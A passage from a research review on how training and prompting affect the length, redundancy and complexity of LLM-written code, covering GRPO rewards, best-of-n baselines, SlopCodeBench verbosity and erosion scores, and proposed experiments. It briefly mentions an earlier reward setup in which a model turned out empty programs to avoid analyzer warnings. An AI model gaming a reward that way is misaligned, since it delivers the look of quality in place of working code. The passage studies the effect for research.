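(0.98 − 0.94) / 0.04 = +1 and (0.90 − 0.94) / 0.04 = −1.

Right and wrong answers receive these same advantages in an evenly split group with no length penalty. Lowering the penalty to 0.001 per line doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. If two of the four programs fail, the failures account for nearly all the variation and length hardly matters. The pressure to shorten code would therefore grow as the model solves more of its training problems. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give advantages of only +0.04 and −0.04 in the all-passing group.

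A penalty per line would favor the compressed loop over the plain one, as the Maintainability Index does. A penalty per token would reduce the incentive to join lines but add an incentive to shorten names.

Another approach adjusts a model's style during generation. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to readable code, then add them as the model writes. Fein and colleagues' correction for length bias instead removes a direction from a reward model. An adjustable setting suits readability because programmers disagree about it, but the method still needs a definition. Gao and colleagues define readability by clear names, low cyclomatic complexity and a high density of comments, so turning their setting up should, if anything, lengthen the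 code.

### Training compared with sampling

A technique that calls a model four times has an advantage over a single call even if the technique is useless, because a developer could draw four programs and keep the best one. Kadam therefore compared techniques for improving code at equal budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls. The main experiment covered Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4.

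The baseline is best-of-n sampling. This version discards programs that fail the example tests in the prompt, then keeps the one with the lowest count of warnings from Pylint and two security checkers, with each warning weighted by importance.

Kadam also trained the two Gemma models in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning on programs that passed their tests and had no warnings
- DPO on pairs of passing programs, with the one that had fewer warnings preferred
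- GRPO with a reward for passing the tests without warnings

Both programs in each DPO pair worked, so the preference depended only on the warnings. The pairs in Sivapiran and Uddin's study lacked this control. With a budget of four calls, each trained model generated four programs and picked one, just as the baseline did. Any difference from the baseline therefore comes from the training. The budget does not include the computation used for training.

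Kadam checked for improvements beyond the warnings using measures not used in training or selection, including Cognitive Complexity, length-corrected ratings from two model judges, and security tests. The table shows some results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with many more tests, and the recent contests took place after the model's training data ended.

| Technique | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive Complexity | Judge's rating (1–5) | HumanEval+ | Recent contests |
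|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Best of 4 | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Revision after warnings | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 | 85.5% | 28.0% |
| GRPO | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |

All three kinds of training reduced warnings more than best-of-4 sampling did, but their advantages in complexity and in the judge's ratings were too small to distinguish from chance. Revising the code after each round of warnings removed the most warnings, but the judge rated the result well below the best-of-4 programs. The same happened with the other three models.

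Kadam concludes that fine-tuning beats sampling only on the warnings that its own analyzers count. This mostly holds, but the smaller Gemma model is a partial exception. The judge rated its programs 0.10 points higher than the best-of-4 programs after supervised fine-tuning and 0.17 points higher after GRPO, both beyond the margin of error. After DPO, it rated them 0.08 points lower. A second judge, from another company, also found gains for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO and a loss for DPO. Human raters found no clear difference for any of the three methods, with gaps of at most 0.07 points and a margin of error of about 0.26.

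The GRPO result is more encouraging than REAL's first attempt. When the reward required passing tests, the model produced code with fewer warnings without resorting to empty programs. On the larger Gemma model, all three kinds of training lowered the HumanEval+ score by 8 to 11 points compared with a single call. The recent contests show no such loss, though a loss of less than about six points is still possible. The model may have seen the HumanEval+ problems before, or its score, at 96 per cent, may have had little room to move except down.

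### What happened to program length

Kadam also reports that when a single call included an instruction to write high-quality code, all four models wrote programs that were 9 to 14 per cent longer. These programs also had more analyzer warnings, both per line and per program.

Best-of-4 sampling instead made programs 2 to 13 per cent shorter than a single call did. A selection rule based on warnings tends to favor short programs, but the judge's ratings also rose for every model, so the selected programs were probably not just stripped down.

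These figures describe the code itself, without any preference training. They suggest that a reward based on warnings might also lead to shorter programs, but the selection rule could have a different effect in training, where a model can learn to write programs it would never have sampled before.

### One technique out of 66

Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model, including those of Weyssow and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, and compared each with best-of-n sampling on the main measure for its goal. Only CodeChain, which prompts a model to revise its program into reusable parts, beat best-of-n sampling by more than the margin of error. Another 22 techniques did worse by more than that margin, and the differences for the other 43 fell within it.

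One success in 66 is no better than luck. With a 95 per cent interval, a technique with no real advantage has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to win, so luck alone would produce about 1.7 successes in 66. Yet 51 of the techniques had beaten a single call on every measure of their goal, so much of the published progress could come from making more calls.

This comparison puts trained models at a disadvantage, because they typically used one call per task while the baseline used about four. None of the ten training techniques beat that baseline on every measure of the technique's goal, but three beat a best-of-2 baseline. A trained model that matched best-of-4 sampling with a single call would cut the cost of generating each program by three quarters.

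Another problem is that the test measures readability mainly by Pylint score, and the baseline chooses programs partly by their Pylint warnings. The 15 techniques that aim at readability or maintainability therefore had to beat the baseline on nearly the same measure it uses to select programs. Thirteen of them did improve on a single call. Blind human ratings might rank the techniques differently.

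### How far to trust the review

Kadam is the sole author of the review. Claude Opus 5.5 decided which titles and abstracts to keep, judged most of the full papers and recorded the direction of each result, and Kadam checked these decisions. A colleague at Kadam's company, working from a random sample without seeing the model's answers, agreed with 91 per cent of the decisions on titles and abstracts, 80 per cent of those on full papers and 79 per cent of the recorded directions. The other human raters were also colleagues at the company.

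The review also leaves out 687 of the 1,777 papers sought because Kadam could not obtain their full text. Claims about gaps in the literature are therefore less certain than the experimental results, which don't depend on the screening.

The experiments have limits. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the models tested and one of the two judges, although the second judge mostly agreed with it. The experiments trained only two models, mainly on short Python tasks. The maintainability measures include programs that fail their tests, so a technique could look better by producing short, broken code. This is a serious weakness in a study of concise programs, and reporting the same measures for only the passing programs would fix it.

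### An experiment on readability rewards

None of these experiments trained a model against a reward model that had learned readability from programmers' choices, though Themis could supply such a reward. Kadam lists learned reward models among the least studied signals for any aspect of code quality.

A researcher could train the same starting model in four ways. In every run, a program that fails its tests would earn 0. The runs would differ in what a passing program earns:

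| Run | Reward for a passing program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 plus a readability score between 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | The same as run 2, with a readability model trained on length-balanced pairs |
| 4 | 1 minus a small charge per line |

The readability model should receive only the program, because a longer explanation could otherwise raise the score. For run 3, the researcher would balance the pairs as Singhal and colleagues did. Comparing runs 2 and 3 would show how much of any change in length came from the preference data. The researcher should also avoid dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. Otherwise, once most programs pass, small errors in the readability score would carry as much weight as correctness.

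Run 1 would also provide the baseline. For each problem, the researcher would draw several programs from run 1 and keep the passing one with the highest readability score. If run 2 does no better than this baseline with the same number of calls, its training is no improvement over selecting from run 1's programs.

The evaluation would need to record code lines, comment lines, explanation length and reasoning length separately. Hidden tests should include missing values and other special cases, to catch programs that became shorter by dropping necessary checks. Programmers would compare pairs of programs that behave alike, without knowing which run produced which program. A second group would change the programs to meet new requirements, and the researcher would record how long this took and whether the changed programs worked.

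The number of comparisons matters because programmers disagree so much about style. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of 55 to 45, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researcher would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

independent comparisons for each pair of runs. Several ratings of the same program would count for less than the same number spread over different programs.

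If programs from run 2 grew longer while those from run 3 did not, length in the preference data would be the likely cause. The programmers' choices and how well the programs worked after the changes would show whether the added length was worthwhile. If run 2 instead produced shorter programs that programmers preferred and could change at least as easily, that would be direct evidence that preference training can reward concise code.

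## Measurements of code written by released models

Many released models have gone through both preference training and training on tests. Measurements of the code they write depend heavily on the task. On single problems, models often write shorter programs than people do. When a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) keeps extending its own program, the code accumulates redundant lines.

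### One program, several specifications

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its files from the previous one, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal structure. Hidden tests check the result.

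One problem asks for a code search tool. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text and regular expressions. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on program structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite or copy it to support JavaScript and C++.

No model solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 per cent of the checkpoints. Tests from earlier checkpoints still apply later, so one early mistake can cause a model to fail the remaining checkpoints in a problem.

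### Verbosity and erosion

Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both / all lines.

The wasteful patterns include variables used only once and checks for an empty list before a loop that would do nothing anyway.

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f has a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity G and its source lines L:

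mass(f) = G(f) × √L(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with G above 10 / total mass of all functions.

Suppose a 100-line program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the options | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Print the results | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Find the matches | 12 | 36 | 72 |

Only the last function is above the threshold, so erosion is 72/100, or 0.72. If 20 of the program's lines match a wasteful pattern, 15 are duplicates and 5 are both, verbosity is (20 + 15 − 5)/100, or 0.30.

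Neither score measures length. A 1,000-line program with 300 redundant lines also has a verbosity of 0.30. Erosion is also sensitive to the threshold. Splitting the largest function into two with complexities of 6 and 7 would lower erosion from 0.72 to 0, although the program would have the same number of decision points.

### How the programs changed

Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77 per cent of runs, and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

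In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool for managing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read its options with a module from Python's standard library. By the last version, the model had replaced the module with a hand-written loop that had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

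Duplicated code accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. Duplication rose by 96 per cent, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3 per cent. Agents therefore wrote wasteful lines at about the same rate from the first checkpoint onwards, while duplicated code accumulated later.

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether the measures predict a lower pass rate or higher cost at the next checkpoint. Erosion had almost no correlation with pass rate (−0.02) and a weak one with cost (0.17). Line count correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). Long programs may be costly to extend partly because they come from harder problems and later checkpoints, but these figures give little reason to prefer erosion to line count as a warning sign.

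### Comparison with 473 repositories

For a human baseline, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

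The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. Only 18 repositories exceeded the agents' average verbosity. Popularity made little difference, with group averages between 0.18 and 0.21.

The gap is large, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. The researchers designed the patterns to catch waste seen in agents' code, so the score may miss wasteful habits that are more common among people. The two groups also wrote different programs. An agent's step adds a set of features to a small program, whereas a step in a human repository runs from one sampled commit to the next, often in a project so large that new code barely changes the average. Some of the duplication in human code is deliberate. The Transformers library scored 0.45 because it keeps separate files for each model architecture. In a fairer test, programmers would build the same tools through the same checkpoints.

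### What quality prompts changed

Orlanski and colleagues' standard prompt instructs the agent to satisfy the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do." They also tried an "anti-slop" prompt that lists faults to avoid, including unusual defensive checks, single-use variables, trivial wrappers, heavy nesting and comments a person wouldn't add.

| Model | Verbosity: standard, anti-slop | Erosion: standard, anti-slop | Checkpoints fully passed: standard, anti-slop |
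|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.42 | 11.2%, 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33, 0.24 | 0.51, 0.28 | 10.7%, 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.21 | 14.8%, 9.2% |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. The abstract gives an initial reduction of up to a third in both scores. A summary of the results gives maximum reductions of 62.3 per cent for erosion and 34.8 per cent for verbosity, but the detailed results give 57.6 and 35.6 per cent. The averages in the table fit the detailed results, so the abstract understates the effect on erosion.

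The prompts lowered the starting level but generally did not slow the decline, which averaged 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with cleaner code than it started with. Costs rose by an average of 12.1 per cent with the anti-slop prompt and another that asked for a plan first. These two prompts also tended to lower the number of checkpoints passed, although with one run per prompt some of that drop could be chance.

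In Kadam's experiments, a general request for high-quality code led to more analyzer warnings and left complexity almost unchanged. A list of specific faults may work better because a model could respond to "high quality" by adding checks and documentation.

### Newer models and more reasoning

Among the 15 models in the paper, average verbosity ranged from 0.32 for GPT-5.5 to 0.51 for Kimi K2.6. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by a company that supports the benchmark, adds newer models:

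| Model | Reasoning effort | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 0.38 | 0.66 | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 0.39 | 0.79 | 15.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 0.36 | 0.75 | 13.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.23 | 0.70 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.16 | 0.56 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.35 | 0.70 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.24 | 0.50 | 12.8% |
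| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.24 | 0.47 | 13.3% |

Several of these models write much less redundant code than the models in the paper, but the complexity of their code is still concentrated in a few large functions. GPT-6 Astra at its higher setting scores below the human average for verbosity, but that comparison needs care because the scoring seems to have changed. An earlier copy of the leaderboard from Snorkel AI gave GPT-5.5 a verbosity of 0.27, and what looks like the same run now has 0.32. The current leaderboard also lists 83 per cent of Astra's lines as matching wasteful patterns but gives it a verbosity of only 16 per cent, which is impossible if verbosity counts those lines.

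All three models tested at two effort settings wrote less redundant code when they reasoned more. This is some evidence against the idea that long reasoning leads to bloated code. However, the leaderboard doesn't report program length, and the two Astra runs used different versions of the agent software. Cleaner code did not reliably pass more tests.

### Feedback during the work

Reminding agents throughout a run can work where a single prompt at the start did not. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) sent agents a short report after each turn that changed code. The report listed all changed functions with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. A control group received the same instructions without the measurements.

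On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, the control runs of three models ended with erosion between 0.43 and 0.70. With the reports, their erosion fell to almost zero. For the fourth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, erosion had already fallen by 0.38, to 0.05, with the reminder alone.

Most of this improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18 per cent of the difference in erosion remained for the first three models. The agents did simplify some code, since total branching fell by 14 to 21 per cent and verbosity also improved. The reports had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the programs passed.

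### Shorter programs on single problems

In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 1,164 Python problems and compared the correct programs with reference solutions. The models usually wrote code that was "shorter yet more complicated", with fewer lines and slightly higher cyclomatic complexity than the references. Claude 3 wrote shorter and simpler programs, probably because it called library functions instead of writing the logic itself.

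Newer studies of single problems mostly find that models write shorter code, but their results on complexity differ. *PROBE* (2026) found generated programs generally shorter than the references, and simpler in every language except Python. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5 series models wrote shorter but more complex solutions than humans did. Improta and colleagues, who used real GitHub functions as the references, found that the models' versions had about half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity.

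The choice of reference explains part of this conflict. A solution to a practice problem does one small job, and the references for HumanEval+, one of Dou and colleagues' benchmarks, average 11 lines. A function from a working project may contain error handling that its description doesn't mention, so a model that sees only the description tends to write something shorter and simpler.

Verbosity also differs from length because it is the fraction of lines that are redundant, so a shorter program can be more verbose. A 50-line program with 22 redundant lines has a verbosity of 0.44, while a 100-line program with 19 has a verbosity of 0.19. A single short function also leaves little room for duplication, and an agent never has to extend it later.

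### AI code in working projects

AI-written code that people choose to keep looks more like human code. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared likely AI-written code on GitHub with older human code from the same repositories. They identified the AI code partly from comments that credited tools such as ChatGPT. Most structural differences were tiny, though the AI code had more comments.

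Mao and colleagues' study can't show whether AI code is longer, because they matched the human files to within 20 per cent of the AI files' length where possible. Duplicated lines made up 14 per cent of the AI code and 28 per cent of the human code, mainly because the human code repeated more across files; duplication within files was similar. Developers had usually selected and edited the AI code before committing it, whereas nobody cleaned up the agents' programs between checkpoints in SlopCodeBench.

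Agents also differ. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes that five agents submitted to real projects. The median changes from Codex, Devin and humans added no comment lines. Comments made up 7.6 per cent of Claude Code's median change and 6.5 per cent of Copilot's. Claude Code also wrote the most deeply nested code, but its changes were much larger.

Lower verbosity might not make agents' code easy to maintain. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had agents make the same follow-up change to a human version and an agent version of a program, both of which had passed their original tests. The agents did worse when building on agent code. Verbosity and complexity did not fully explain the gap. The clearest predictors were subtle differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors, such as the `None` check in version B of the duplicate-removing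 function.

### Before and after Cursor

Comparing projects before and after they adopt an AI tool shows its effect on a whole codebase. Kadam describes a difference-in-differences study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor. This method subtracts the change in projects that did not adopt the tool from the change in those that did. If analyzer warnings rose from 100 to 150 in adopting projects and from 100 to 110 in the others, the estimated effect would be 40 additional warnings.

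The study found a large but short-lived increase in development speed and a substantial, lasting increase in warnings and code complexity. The comparison group helps rule out trends that affected all projects, but a team may adopt Cursor just as it begins an ambitious expansion. Faster development also adds code, and more code usually brings more warnings, so the result doesn't by itself show that individual functions became more bloated.

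Industry data suggest that developers also tidy up old code less. LeadDev (2026) reports that the software companies GitClear and GitKraken analysed 623 million code changes and found that refactoring of old code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does, fell by 74 per cent from 2023 to 2026. Much else changed over this period, and both companies sell tools to developers.

### What developers of models say

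On OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street says that Astra's code needs fewer revisions to reach production quality. This is weak evidence because OpenAI chose the testimonial, and Crepezzi doesn't mention length. But his claim is consistent with the leaderboard, where Astra's verbosity was less than half that of GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort setting. Users don't always want less code, since Cursor complained that GPT-5's code was too terse.

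### What could cause the redundancy

None of these studies varied the preference data, so they can't show whether preference training caused the redundancy, but they help narrow down the possible explanations.

Rewarding models for passing tests could lead to duplicated code even if no one prefers longer programs. Code that passes gets the same reward whether it copies a block or uses a shared function. Copying may even be safer, because changing a separate copy avoids the risk that editing a shared function will break an older feature. GRPO's length bias, which penalises long incorrect responses less per token than short ones, could add to the effect.

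Models might also have learned redundancy from the code in their pretraining data. If they reproduced the average style of maintained Python projects, their verbosity should be near 0.19, less than half the value Orlanski and colleagues measured. But pretraining data also contain tutorials, abandoned projects and other models' code, which may be more redundant.

The anti-slop prompt cut GPT-5.5's verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, so instructions clearly affect verbosity. The agent software's built-in instructions seem to matter less, since Kimi K2.5 scored between 0.43 and 0.46 on the leaderboard in three programs for running agents.

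Repeated editing can explain why duplication grew, but not why the wasteful patterns were already there at the first checkpoint. *TRIM* (2026) proposes that waste also arises when an agent tries several edits while looking for a fix and leaves some unnecessary ones behind. *TRIM* counts an edit as redundant if the program still passes its tests without it. By that standard, version B's check for `None` would be redundant whenever no test covers a missing value, so some of the edits *TRIM* removes may be useful.

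Preference training is a more plausible cause of the wasteful patterns than of the duplication. A rater comparing two answers might take an extra check or a named intermediate step as a sign of care, but would rarely see a program after eight rounds of changes, when most of the duplication has built up.

Verbosity also varies enough within a single model to limit what preference data can explain. Raising the reasoning effort lowered Claude Opus 5.5's verbosity by 0.11, and the anti-slop prompt lowered GPT-5.5's by the same amount. Each drop is more than half the range across the paper's 15 models, and neither required any change in training. A high score therefore partly reflects a model's default behavior, and the model may be able to write much leaner code when asked.

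### Comparing models that share a base

Two released models usually differ in size, pretraining data and post-training. At medium effort, GPT-6 Sol's verbosity is 0.39 and GPT-6 Astra's is 0.23, but outsiders can't tell which part of their training produced the difference.

Versions of one model saved after each training stage would be more informative. A recipe like Tülu 3's suits this test because preference training comes before training on verifiable rewards. A base model is unlikely to manage agent tasks, so the comparison would start after supervised fine-tuning. If, for example, verbosity were 0.25 at that point, 0.35 after DPO and 0.36 after training on verifiable rewards, most of the increase would have come during DPO.

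That result would still not show whether the preferences or the algorithm was responsible. Repeating the DPO stage with length-balanced pairs, as in the proposed experiment on readability rewards, would help separate the two. If verbosity reached 0.35 again, the cause would more likely be DPO itself or another preference in the pairs, such as one for defensive checks, than length.

The order of the training stages could also hide an effect of preference training. Training on tests might amplify a habit that preference training introduced only weakly, and most of the increase would then appear in the last stage. Researchers could check for this by training the fine-tuned model on tests without DPO. They should give each version the same agent software, prompt and token limit, and compare only programs that pass the same tests.
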